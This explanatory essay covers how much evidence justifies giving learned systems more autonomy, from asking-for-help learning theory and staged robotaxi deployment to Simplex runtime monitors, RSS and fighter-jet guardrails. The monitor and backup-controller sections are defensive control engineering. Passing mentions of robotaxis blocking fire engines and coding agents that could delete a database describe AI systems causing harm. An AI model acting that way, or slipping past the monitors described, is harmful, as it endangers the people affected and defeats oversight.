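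In a toy test, an imitator with about half a million possible models recommended restaurants to a travel agency's fussy clients. Over 20 runs, it averaged about 487 requests for help in roughly 12,300 recommendations per run, and no client left. The theorem gives a much weaker guarantee about how soon the requests will stop. It limits the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking, but the limit for this example is about 2 × 10^50 if all the models start out equally likely.

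*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) gives each action a probability of avoiding catastrophe and multiplies these over the agent's lifetime. The agent can ask a mentor for help, and it learns only from the mentor's answers. The first theorem shows that if requests make up an ever smaller share of the agent's steps, then in the worst case the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into so many separate regions that the agent never asks about most of them, and an answer in one region gives no information about the others.

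The second theorem assumes that the mentor's behaviour comes from a known and sufficiently simple class, as measured by Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension or a related measure. The VC version also requires that situations not be too concentrated in any small region. Both versions assume that an action the mentor takes in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. Under these assumptions, an agent that asks for help whenever a situation is too far from those it has asked about can bring both its rate of requests and its total extra risk of catastrophe towards zero as its working life gets longer.

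The decline is very slow. If n numbers describe a situation and T is the number of steps, the upper limit on the share of steps where the system asks for help shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(4n+2)). With ten numbers, halving that limit takes about four trillion times as many steps. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended the result to agents that must also earn rewards in a world that never resets. They improved the rate to T^(−1/(2n+2)). With ten numbers, halving the limit then takes about four million times as many steps. They call the number of requests "only barely sublinear" for large n and say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest that starting with recorded data could improve the limits considerably, because the mentor would not have to cover every kind of situation in person.

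### Rare errors and unfamiliar inputs

For an error rate of 1 in 100,000, conformal prediction needs at least 99,999 calibration cases. With only 3,000, the threshold would have to be the 3,001st score on a list of 3,000, so the guarantee holds only if the robot keeps every option and therefore asks for help every time. With exactly 99,999 cases, the threshold is the highest score on the list, so one strange case could make the robot ask almost constantly.

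Even then, the guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the hospital might have collected. Ren and colleagues use a stricter version, which holds for the particular set collected, at a chosen confidence level. At 95% confidence, the hospital would need about 300,000 cases, as many as the clean trips reliability engineers require. A robot is safer if it asks for help at the right moments, but proving that it does so takes as much evidence as proving that it can work alone.

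As with collisions, the hospital could tolerate more wrong choices if few of them led to injuries. If at most one in 100 wrong choices led to an injury, 999 calibration cases would be enough for the average guarantee, but the hospital would first have to establish that injuries are that rare.

The guarantee also averages over situations. If 1% of trips cross wet floors, a robot with a 5% error limit could make the wrong choice on every wet floor without asking and still stay within the limit. The hospital could calibrate the robot separately for wet floors, but for an error rate of 1 in 100,000 it would need 99,999 trips over wet floors, or about 10 million trips in all.

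Calibration cases also provide little information about situations unlike any of them. A model that divides 100% of its confidence among a fixed set of options will do so for any input, however strange, and may give nearly all of that confidence to one wrong option. Yuan and colleagues found in their 2026 experiments that when none of the robot's possible motions would work, an uncalibrated vision-language model could still choose one instead of rejecting them all.

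Ensembles can fail in the same way. Ren and colleagues gave a language model 20 differently composed prompts for each decision, and in some scenarios the model never chose the right option. The ensemble therefore gave the right option a probability of zero, so even full agreement across the prompts did not show that a decision was safe.

Some evidence suggests that training can help. *INSIGHT* reports that its uncertainty signals remained useful for deciding when to ask for help, even on inputs unlike the training data. Liu and colleagues gave R2-VLA demonstrations of the wrong task while training its uncertainty predictor, so that the predictor would learn when a misleading example was about to cause an error. This method still requires someone to think of the misleading examples. Plaut and colleagues concede in their 2025 paper that their theorem needs the equivalent of a perfect detector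 of unfamiliar situations, and that building one "remains a major open problem".

### Whether anyone can answer in time

In Plaut and colleagues' models, the mentor answers before the agent acts. A robot moving at one metre per second that notices a drip line a metre ahead will reach it in one second, before a person could open a video feed, understand the scene and reply. The robot therefore needs a fallback that is safe without an answer, such as stopping, and must recognise the problem early enough to use it. But stopping can also do harm, as when robotaxis blocked fire engines.

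Waiting may also leave the robot stuck if nobody answers. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has no mentor and can either follow its usual policy or do nothing. If every situation is far from anything familiar, the agent has no safe way to find out when acting would help. A robot in a completely new building could stay safe by standing still, but it would make no deliveries.

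The number of calls matters as much as the time each one takes. If the fleet needed help on 67% of trips, the rate at which KnowNo needed it in the kitchen, it would make 67,000 calls a day. At two minutes each, answering them would take about 280 people working eight-hour shifts without a break. At 1% of trips, four or five people could handle the average load, but the calls would not arrive evenly. A power cut could make hundreds of robots ask for help at once, while the staff were busy with other problems.

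## Extending autonomy by stages

*Staged deployment* means granting autonomy in steps, each with its own limits and evidence, and keeping the option to return to an earlier step. A hospital that started with ten robots instead of 1,000 would learn how often they call for help before it had to hire 280 people to answer. Robotaxi companies begin with a small fleet in part of a city, then add streets, weather conditions and cars as their driving record grows.

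*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) describes a circular problem that makes staged deployment attractive. Only large-scale use can produce enough evidence for high confidence in a car's safety, but a company cannot justify large-scale use without that confidence. A small fleet needs less proof because it can do less harm before someone stops it, and its trips then count as evidence for a larger fleet.

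If the hospital robot were ten times worse than its target, the full fleet would injure about ten people on its first day. Ten robots would take about ten days to injure one person, and the hospital could stop them then. The hospital would have to react quickly in the later stages, though. The full fleet makes about 70 trips a minute, so it would make another 100,000 trips if an incident report took a day to reach someone who could halt the robots.

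A small fleet also gathers evidence slowly. Ten robots would need 300 days to make the 300,000 clean trips that support the target, while the full fleet would need three days. Staging lets the hospital check the record before most of those trips take place, but it does not reduce the number needed.

### How large the next stage can be

The simplest calculation starts from a flat prior. Averaged over every failure rate p between 0 and 1, the probability of n clean trips is the integral of (1 − p)^n, which is 1/(n + 1). The probability of n + m clean trips is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that a robot with n clean trips will make m more:

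chance of m more clean trips = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

For the robot with 3,000 clean trips, this gives a 50% chance of another 3,000, as in Littlewood and Strigini, and a 91% chance of another 300. If the hospital accepts a 10% risk of an injury in each stage, each stage can be one ninth as long as the record before it. The first stage would last 333 trips, and the robot would need 44 stages to reach 300,000 trips.

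The 10% limit applies to each stage separately, so the risks accumulate. By the same formula, the chance of completing all 44 stages without an injury is 1%. A hospital that accepts the flat prior should therefore expect an injury at some stage and decide beforehand how it will respond.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, develop this reasoning for autonomous vehicles without relying on a flat prior. They call it "confidence bootstrapping" because modest initial confidence permits a small amount of operation, and operating without a mishap raises confidence enough to permit more. They make claims about a limited period, such as a 90% probability that a fleet will cause no accidents over the next year. Each period without a mishap extends the *confidence horizon*, which is the amount of further use for which the risk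 of a mishap stays within an accepted limit.

Their method uses conservative Bayesian inference. With the earlier goal of one injury in ten million trips and an accepted risk of 5% per stage, the same 3,000 clean trips justify very different next steps:

| Belief before the 3,000 trips | Further trips with at least a 95% chance of no injury |
|---|---|
| Flat prior | About 160 |
| 50% confidence in the goal | About 600 |
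| 90% confidence in the goal | About 9,000 |

With 90% prior confidence, if the robots complete the next 9,000 trips without an injury, the horizon extends to about 33,000 more. If those are also injury-free, it extends to about 93,000. It can never exceed about 513,000 trips, or five days of work for the full fleet, because even a robot exactly at the goal would have a 5% chance of injuring someone over that many trips.

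The hospital also has to convert trips into time. Ten robots would make 9,000 trips in nine days, but the full fleet would make them in about two hours. Bishop and colleagues show that the horizon, measured in months, lengthens more slowly for a growing fleet than for one of constant size. A company can therefore keep its risk within the limit by slowing production.

As the table shows, the size of the first stage depends mostly on what the assessors believed beforehand. Those who start at 90% can allow 15 times as many trips as those who start at 50%, based on the same record. Bishop and colleagues consider the method sound "in the right circumstances" and most useful early in deployment. They expect confidence to build more easily for a few machines doing limited work in a protected place, such as a self-moving crane in a factory, than for cars sold to millions of people to use anywhere.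 A delivery robot on a fixed hospital route is more like the crane than the cars.

The calculation also assumes that the failure rate stays the same from one stage to the next. Adding robots on the same route may not change it, but adding the emergency department probably will. A software update can also change the failure rate. Salako and Muhammad describe methods for applying evidence from an old version to a new one, but these methods assume that the update was an improvement, and the maker has to justify that assumption with other evidence.

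### Starting before the proof is complete

Koopman and Wagner propose a *positive trust balance* to address the circular problem. A company may deploy a car when the available evidence makes it reasonable to expect that the car will be safe enough, even if the uncertainty is still large. In exchange, the company takes on stricter duties after release.

The expectation that the car will be safe enough rests on rigorous engineering and as much analysis, simulation and testing as practicable. The company must then learn from operation and correct problems quickly, which requires a culture where staff report bad news. Koopman and Wagner reject the excuse that a company can release a poor system because later updates will fix it. Even a small pilot needs a separate decision that the car is expected to be safe enough for that scale.

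They illustrate the remaining uncertainty with an imaginary test programme of 10 billion simulated miles, based on 100 million miles of recorded driving and checked against 10 million miles of road tests. The recordings would miss many types of event that each occur about once in 100 million miles, so the simulations would probably omit them too. Together, these events could still happen often.

Koopman and Wagner want companies to track *safety performance indicators* so that they can find problems without waiting for crashes. These indicators are measurements tied to specific claims in the *safety case*, the structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. If one claim is that a hospital robot always stays at least half a metre from patients, each closer pass counts against the claim, even if nobody is hurt. Near misses are usually far more common than injuries,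 so the hospital can learn from them sooner.

Koopman later criticised a simpler form of staging, which uses a run without mishaps to justify further testing. In the talk *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), he argued that this exposes other road users to undue risk and that phased releases of software updates have the same problem. He proposed building up the safety case instead of relying on the mileage. The hospital's numbers support the objection, since even a robot ten times worse than its target would probably pass a first stage of 3,000 trips. Bishop and colleagues' method partly answers the objection by requiring prior evidence, which someone must still supply.

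*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025), from BMW, draws some of the evidence for a car's safety from its components. It uses the term "approval trap" for trying to prove a finished car's safety by road testing alone, which would take a large fleet many years. In its example, three sensors each meet 1,000 pedestrians and miss none, one and two of them respectively. With a flat prior, their estimated failure probabilities are 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. The car brakes if at least two sensors detect the pedestrian, so it fails only when at least two miss. If the sensors fail independently, that happens about once in 91,000 encounters. Testing the braking system as a whole would take about 100 times as many encounters to support the same estimate.

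The saving depends on the sensors failing independently, and heavy rain could blind more than one at once. Werling and colleagues assume independence only for this first calculation, and their framework includes a separate analysis of simultaneous failures. BMW also kept the first stage narrow, limiting its first system that let drivers take their eyes off the road to motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres per hour.

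### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo repeats its safety review as the service grows. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the company applies it before safety-relevant software updates, before expanding into new areas, and before introducing a new vehicle. Favarò and colleagues describe the twelve criteria:

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Causes of hazards, from broken parts to foreseeable misuse, and whether each exceeds its risk target |
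| Cybersecurity | How feasible an attack would be and how much harm it could do |
| Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its tests, and the risk from any that have not |
| Collision avoidance testing | How the car handles conflicts that other road users start, compared with a reference model of driver behaviour |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles at each level of severity, compared with human driving |
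| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars |
| Rules of the road | How well the car obeys traffic law |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity assessment | Performance in situations likely to cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |
| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each software bug |
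| Risk management | Gaps between intended and expected behaviour, and whether staff close them on time |
| Field safety | New sources of risk in the operating fleet |

The list combines several approaches that specialists usually defend separately. Predicted collision risk is a reliability engineering measure, and collision avoidance testing uses groups of scenarios. The rate at which new high-severity situations appear resembles the Good–Turing estimate, though Waymo uses it as a qualitative guide. The criterion for impeded progress covers stopped cars, such as those that got in the way of San Francisco's firefighters.

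Three levels of staff take part in the decision. Each evaluation method has an owner, who proposes its targets and reports the results for a new release. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board makes the final decision. The board also approves the targets before the evaluation begins, which makes it harder to lower them after a disappointing result.

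The board decides how to release the software as well as whether to release it. It can exclude difficult conditions such as dense fog, send the new version to part of the fleet first, cap the total mileage, and divide that mileage among cities based on how well Waymo understands each one. As with the hospital, the expected number of injuries is the failure rate multiplied by the number of miles. If the true rate is ten times higher than Waymo predicted, a mileage cap one-tenth as large keeps the expected harm the same.

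After release, staff watch for differences between the predictions and the cars' behaviour, and they can suspend all or part of the service. Favarò and colleagues report that single events have blocked a whole deployment or restricted an active one, although a failure on one criterion seldom decides the outcome by itself.

The committee and the board weigh the twelve results by judgement because no formula combines them. Favarò and colleagues argue that nobody can yet add up the risks from so many different sources. Judgement draws on far more information than any single number, but it is hard for an outsider to check. All three levels belong to the company. The team that writes Waymo's safety case is separate from the people who run the evaluations, but it also works for Waymo. Without published targets, outsiders cannot tell whether a release passed easily or narrowly.

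### California's three stages

California requires manufacturers to test autonomous vehicles first with a safety driver and then without one before applying to deploy them commercially. Each testing phase requires at least 50,000 miles of driving for light vehicles, or 500,000 for heavy ones. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the current rules on 28 April. The Lucid, Uber and Nuro robotaxis in the Bay Area are in the second testing phase.

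If a car completes 50,000 miles without a crash, the zero-failure formula puts its crash rate below about one in 17,000 miles at 95% confidence. Human drivers crash much less often than that. The first row below uses Chen and Shladover's rate for Uber drivers in San Francisco, and the other rows are derived from the RAND study's national figures.

| Event | Human drivers: one per | How many times higher the limit from 50,000 clean miles is |
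|---|---|---|
| Any crash, San Francisco Uber drivers | 65,000 miles | 4 |
| Reported crash, United States | 530,000 miles | 32 |
| Reported injury, United States | 1.3 million miles | 78 |
| Death, United States | 92 million miles | 5,500 |

Requiring 50,000 miles without a crash can still catch a very bad system. A car with the crash rate of Cruise's paid driverless service would have only a 4% chance of passing. At the rate of Waymo's driverless cars, the chance would be 49%, so even a good car will often have a minor crash. Fifty cars that each drive 100 miles a day would finish a phase in ten days. Miles driven with a safety driver are weaker evidence than driverless miles.

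The mileage is only a minimum, and most of the proof has to come from the safety case. According to the law firm Covington, the safety case must cover at least 14 areas specified by the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The DMV evaluates its substance and may bring in outside experts. Before granting a deployment permit, the DMV must be satisfied that the car does not pose an "unreasonable risk" of accident, injury or death, but the regulations do not define that phrase. Regulators therefore face the same question as Waymo's board while knowing less about the software.

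A company cannot reuse its permit for a substantially different service. Covington lists seven kinds of change that require a modified permit, including a different level of automation and different days of operation. For each modification, the company must meet further mileage, safety-case and documentation requirements. Under a similar rule, a hospital could not extend a weekday trial to weekends, when fewer staff are working, without collecting evidence for weekends.

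The rules also make it easier to reduce autonomy, because the DMV can limit a company's fleet size, locations or speed, or the weather in which its cars may drive, without revoking the permit. A car with a fault that appears only in rain, for example, could lose permission to drive in rain but still drive in dry weather. Companies must report system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking as well as collisions, which gives regulators some of the early warnings that Koopman and Wagner recommend.

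Other states require much less. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (Ahsan, Al Hasan and colleagues, 2026) compared ten jurisdictions as of January 2026, before California's new rules. Georgia and North Carolina had no special programme for autonomous vehicles, so an operator could begin after meeting ordinary requirements such as registration and insurance. Arizona and Washington asked companies to certify themselves and report afterwards. Texas required a permit but asked for far less detail than California, and the District of Columbia still required a safety driver. A company can therefore skip California's stages by starting elsewhere.

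The United States has no national system for certifying autonomous cars, but federal rules can limit the size of a fleet. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, builds cars without steering wheels or pedals and sought an exemption from federal standards that assume a human driver. Such exemptions limited a manufacturer to 2,500 vehicles a year. The cap limits the harm an unusual design can do, but unlike the restrictions in California's phases, it does not loosen when the cars perform well.

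### Tesla's ten billion miles

In January 2026, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, proposed a threshold based on data instead of stages, writing that safe unsupervised driving needs "roughly 10 billion miles of training data". He was replying to a discussion of whether the chipmaker Nvidia could catch up with Tesla, according to CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026). Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026) reports that he had earlier suggested 6 billion miles would be enough.

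In early May 2026, Tesla's customers passed 10 billion total miles driven with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which requires a driver to stay ready to take over. Carscoops reported that about 3.7 billion of those miles were in cities and that the fleet was adding about 29 million miles a day.

Musk's threshold of 10 billion miles resembles the learning theorists' criterion because it counts training examples. But a theorist would derive the number from a tolerable failure rate and a confidence level, and Musk gave neither. The threshold is 36 times the RAND study's test distance of 275 million miles, but Tesla cannot count its miles as a test because human drivers were there to prevent crashes and the software kept changing. Tesla's safety page reports one major collision per 5.3 million supervised miles, compared with one per 660,000 miles for the average American driver. However, Electrek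 points out that Tesla and the government data it cites count crashes differently.

Customers still had to supervise their cars after Tesla passed the threshold. *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026) reported on 21 October that Tesla now planned to offer customers unsupervised driving in the second quarter of 2027. Owners would first have to add their cars to Tesla's Robotaxi fleet, and the cars would drive unsupervised only where the Robotaxi service runs. The service covered parts of six metropolitan areas, mostly on low-speed routes, and still used safety drivers in the San Francisco Bay Area. Tesla had set its target in miles of data, but it was extending autonomy zone by zone, as Waymo does.

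The evidence from driverless operation covers far fewer than 10 billion miles. In July, Tesla's AI chief cited more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). By the zero-failure formula, the rate of notable incidents would be below about one in 127,000 miles, though how reassuring that is depends on what Tesla considers notable.

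By February 2026, Tesla had reported 14 crashes involving its Austin robotaxis in about 800,000 miles, or about one per 57,000 miles. Electrek calls this roughly four times the human rate in similar urban conditions. But it is only slightly higher than Chen and Shladover's rate for Uber drivers in San Francisco, so how alarming the record looks depends on the human benchmark. A regulator who wants to use crash rates to decide when a stage ends has to choose the benchmark beforehand.

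Lambert reported that the service had reached nearly 2 million unsupervised miles by October. On 2 December, Tesla announced a total of 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari noted in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether this total included supervised driving. Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million autonomous miles and one more year to drive the next 10 million, and had passed 200 million by August 2026. With a flat prior, any kind of failure that did not occur in the first 10 million miles would have had about an even chance of occurring in the second 10 million.

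### What nine companies do

Companies that say less in public than Tesla and Waymo seem no closer to a common rule. For a study released in July 2026, Song and colleagues interviewed one expert at each of nine companies in six countries about how they test automated driving. None described a universal threshold for ending a phase of testing. The companies combined requirements, crash and success rates, scenario coverage and comparisons with human drivers, and used engineering judgement where the boundary was unclear.

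One engineer described releasing a system in phases, each with a mileage target. Two experts also looked for *saturation*, the point at which a system has driven far enough and its behaviour still matches expectations. Testers can use saturation to notice when testing has stopped revealing new problems. But a hospital robot that keeps driving down the same dry corridor will reach saturation quickly, possibly before a rare failure has had time to appear.

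Two of the experts also said that time and resources can determine how much testing a company performs. If a hospital ends the supervised phase because its contract with the attendants runs out, the robot's record is no stronger as a result. Writing down the release criterion before the phase begins would at least show whether the evidence or the budget ended it.

Nine experts cannot represent the whole industry, and the researchers found seven of them through existing contacts. But the sample includes large manufacturers in Europe and China, and the experts agreed that deciding what is "safe enough" remains difficult. One expert used formal safety arguments and still found the top-level question unresolved.

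### Prescriptions and coding agents

Staging is easier when a person can check the system's decisions before they take effect. In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which software from Doctronic renews prescriptions. Under the published plan, physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the software could renew that class on its own. The software could not renew certain riskier medicines, including opioid painkillers.

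When a physician rejects a renewal, the rejection records the software's mistake and prevents the harm. The supervised record can therefore include errors of the kind that a crash count for self-driving cars would miss because a safety driver intervened. Testing each class of medicine separately also prevents hundreds of easy renewals of one medicine from being counted as evidence that the software can handle a difficult one.

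Even if physicians found no mistakes in 250 renewals, the error rate for that class could be as high as 1.2% at 95% confidence. With a flat prior, the chance of another 250 without a mistake would be 50%. The review would probably expose a common fault, such as misreading a standard dose, but it could easily miss a dangerous interaction that affects one patient in 1,000. Physicians may also check less carefully after dozens of correct renewals in a row.

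Individual users of AI coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer, often decide when to give the agent more autonomy. They can approve each action or let the agent act without asking. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that new users of its agent, Claude Code, let it take every action without asking in about 20% of sessions. Among users who had completed about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

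Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interpreted this as a shift from approving every step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That interpretation is plausible, but the figures compare people with different amounts of experience, and those who keep using an agent may have been more trusting, or had easier tasks, from the start.

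Users of coding agents rarely have a written criterion for granting autonomy. Even 750 sessions without a serious mistake would show only that such mistakes happen in fewer than about one session in 250, and a new version of the model may behave differently. Many errors in code are easy to reverse if the programmer keeps earlier versions, so it can be reasonable to grant autonomy on such a short record. Deleting a customer database or sending an email is harder to undo, and a user who has watched the agent edit files for months may have no record of how it handles either.

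## Limiting what the system can do

A hospital can rule out some accidents without any record of how its robot behaves. If the motor cannot drive the robot faster than walking pace, no software error can make it hit a patient at running speed. Many control engineers and specialists in formal verification want to base safety on limits like this because they doubt that anyone can ever certify a learned component from experience.

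Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, make this case in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They expect the public to tolerate at most one death per billion hours of driverless driving, a thousandth of the human rate. Testing for that would take about 30 billion miles, and changing one line of the planning software would mean starting again. They don't think simulation solves the problem either. A simulator may predict one version's crash rate correctly and still be wrong about the next, if the new version behaves oddly and confuses human drivers in a way nobody modelled.

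Mathematicians can prove some properties of a neural network directly, but Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Synergistic Simplex* that the proof methods do not scale to the large networks that drive cars. *Runtime assurance* restricts what the learned controller may do instead of proving properties of it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the controller may act freely only while the conditions for safe operation hold.

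### A simple controller in reserve

The computer scientist Lui Sha described the best-known design, the *Simplex architecture*, in a 2001 article. It has three parts, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025): a high-performance controller that nobody has to trust, a simple safe controller as a backup, and a monitor that decides which of them is in charge. They interact as follows:

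1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state that the command would lead to.
3. If the backup could still recover from that state, the system carries out the command.
4. Otherwise the monitor rejects the command, and the backup takes over.

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains that the monitor does not need to determine whether a command is correct, because an incorrect command does no harm as long as the backup can recover from the result.

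The monitor has to switch to the backup before the system reaches a safety limit. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's article, Foo compares switching at the limit to stopping a car just before it hits a wall. Engineers therefore calculate a smaller *recovery region*, from which the backup can return the system to normal without crossing a limit. For some systems, they can find this region with a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity similar to energy that keeps falling while the backup is in control. If its value is low enough at the switch, the system cannot reach the limit.

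The Boeing 777 uses the same principle. Its normal flight controller is complex, while its secondary controller is based on control laws from the 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. Sha explains that the normal controller should keep the aircraft in conditions the secondary controller can handle.

Engineers then need to verify only the simple part and its connections to the rest. They have to show that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple part, that it always runs on time, and that it works despite every fault they have allowed for.

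### A speed limit for the hospital robot

Suppose learned software chooses the hospital robot's route and speed, and the backup is a brake. Let d be the distance at which the sensors reliably detect a person, ρ the reaction time and a the deceleration. At speed v, the robot travels vρ before it starts to brake and v²/(2a) while braking. It can stop in time if

vρ + v²/(2a) ≤ d,

which means that its speed must satisfy

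v ≤ √(a²ρ² + 2ad) − aρ.

For example, the robot might have a range of 2 metres, a reaction time ρ of half a second, and a deceleration a of 1 m/s² on a dry floor or 0.4 m/s² on a wet one. If the robot is moving at speed v, a person walking towards it at speed w covers a distance of w(ρ + v/a) before it stops. This distance and the robot's own stopping distance must together fit within the 2 metres.

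| Situation | Speed limit (m/s) |
|---|---|
| Dry floor, person standing still | 1.56 |
| Wet floor, person standing still | 1.08 |
| Dry floor, person approaching at 1.5 m/s | 0.55 |
| Wet floor, person approaching at 1.5 m/s | 0.27 |

A robot travelling at the first limit on a wet floor would need 3.8 metres to stop, nearly twice its sensor range. At the last limit it would take almost four minutes to cover a 60-metre corridor, compared with under 40 seconds at the first. The hospital could apply the lower limits only when the floor is wet, but then the robot would have to recognise wet floors.

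### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues apply similar reasoning to traffic in a model called *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS). RSS is a mathematical version of five common-sense rules, including "do not hit someone from behind" and "be careful of areas with limited visibility".

For the first rule, they imagine that the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The car behind speeds up during its reaction time ρ, then brakes only gently. The minimum distance between them is

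d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a_accel ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_accel)² / (2 a_min) − v_f² / (2 a_max),

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, a_accel is the rear car's greatest acceleration, a_min is the least braking it must apply, and a_max is the hardest braking it expects from the front car. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers while reacting, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a reaction time of half a second and values of 2, 4 and 8 m/s² for a_accel, a_min and a_max, the gap must be at least 40 metres.

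The proof that the rear car never hits the front one uses induction. The rear car starts from a safe gap. Whenever the gap becomes too small, it must brake after its reaction time until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it has stopped, it may not set off again until the gap is safe. The formula guarantees no collision during this response, so each safe period leads to another. When several cars are nearby, the car calculates an acceleration limit for each one and obeys the strictest. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the model, including for cars driving towards each other, which share responsibility for braking.

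The proof assumes that the front car never brakes harder than a_max, and that the rear car measures distances correctly, reacts within ρ and can brake at a_min. If the front car hits a stationary lorry and stops dead, the rear car would need a gap of 65 metres to avoid a collision. With a 40-metre gap, a rear car braking at a_min would hit it at about 50 km/h. A cautious designer could assume that any car might stop dead, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that such large gaps would prevent a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to set the values of a_max, a_min and ρ.

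If ice limits the rear car's braking to 1 m/s² while the front car still has dry road, the gap in the example grows to 206 metres. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) warns that the surroundings can make a situation unsafe even when every vehicle has followed the rules, and that few people would want to use a car that always kept a single distance based on the worst case.

RSS is meant to ensure only that the car never causes a crash, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot prevent them from hitting it. A release criterion that counts injuries would include injuries from those crashes, so meeting RSS does not guarantee a low injury rate.

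### Guardrails on a fighter jet

Aircraft already use runtime assurance. Some military jets carry a system that predicts when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, rolls the wings level and pulls up. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a gentler design on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. Their software, Guardrails, repeatedly simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, and finds the smallest margin h by which the aircraft would stay within its limits. It then blends the pilot's command with the backup's:

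command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup, where λ = e^(−βh).

When the aircraft is far from any limit, λ is close to zero and the pilot flies normally. As the margin shrinks to zero, λ rises to 1 and the backup takes over completely. The constant β determines how early the software begins to intervene.

In September 2024, a human pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force, the acceleration the crew feel. Guardrails passed all 14 tests, though the g-force briefly exceeded its limit by a fraction of a g because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than the model assumed. If the tests were treated as random trials, 14 successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 19%, so the case for Guardrails depends mainly on the mathematics and on how well the model matches the aircraft.

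A pilot trying to break the rules is a reasonable stand-in for a faulty AI because the software treats commands from either in the same way. Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that the US Air Force has since put a third-party AI agent on the X-62 and, in April 2026, tested safety rules in the same programme that keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users.

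### What a limit does for the evidence

A proof replaces some questions about rare accidents with questions that engineers can answer quickly. The robot's speed limit depends on its sensor range, reaction time and braking, all of which engineers can measure. They could stage 300 emergency stops on wet floors in a few days. If the robot stopped in time in all of them, they could be 95% confident that it would fail to in at most 1% of such stops. The 3,000 supervised trips crossed wet floors only 30 times, and the robot may never have had to brake hard on one.

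The proof and these measurements also give assessors a reason for confidence before the trial begins, so they need fewer clean trips. But they justify confidence only about the accidents the speed limit prevents. If half of all injuries would come from something else, such as a cart tipping over, the limit gives little reason to believe that the robot meets its overall goal.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues claim a much larger reduction in testing for cars. Once they have proved the planning is safe, only sensing errors remain, and they would check those against about 100,000 hours of recorded driving instead of a billion hours on the road. They could still use the recordings after changing the planning software, because the car's decisions affect what its sensors detect much less than they affect whether it crashes.

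Their method relies on redundant sensing. If two independent systems each missed something dangerous once in about 32,000 hours, both would do so in the same hour about once in a billion hours. By the zero-failure formula, 95,000 hours without a miss could support the 32,000-hour rate for each system. As with BMW's three sensors, the reduction in testing depends on the systems failing independently.

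A limit can also cap the harm a failure does. The energy of an impact grows with the square of the speed, so a robot moving at 0.55 m/s hits with an eighth of the energy it would have at 1.56 m/s. The cap applies even if the robot never detects a person in its way, provided the speed limit is built into the motor.

A verified top speed also helps engineers estimate what share of collisions would cause an injury, which they can't learn from the robot's clean record. If they also know the robot's weight, they can measure the forces on crash-test dummies. If the tests supported a figure of at most one injury in 100 collisions, and no attendant had to prevent a collision during the 3,000 trips, the engineers would be close to proving that the robot meets its target. But the dummies would have to represent frail patients, because even a slight push can make a frail person fall and break a hip.

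### Whether the monitor can see

A brake helps only if something triggers it, and the trigger often depends on machine learning. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate layer that checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo calls this layer "AI-based", so it lacks the simple, verified core that Sha had in mind. In Axios's *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's head of onboard software says that even the best AI models still hallucinate. The company also says nothing can substitute for fully autonomous miles, so it treats the layer as an addition to experience.

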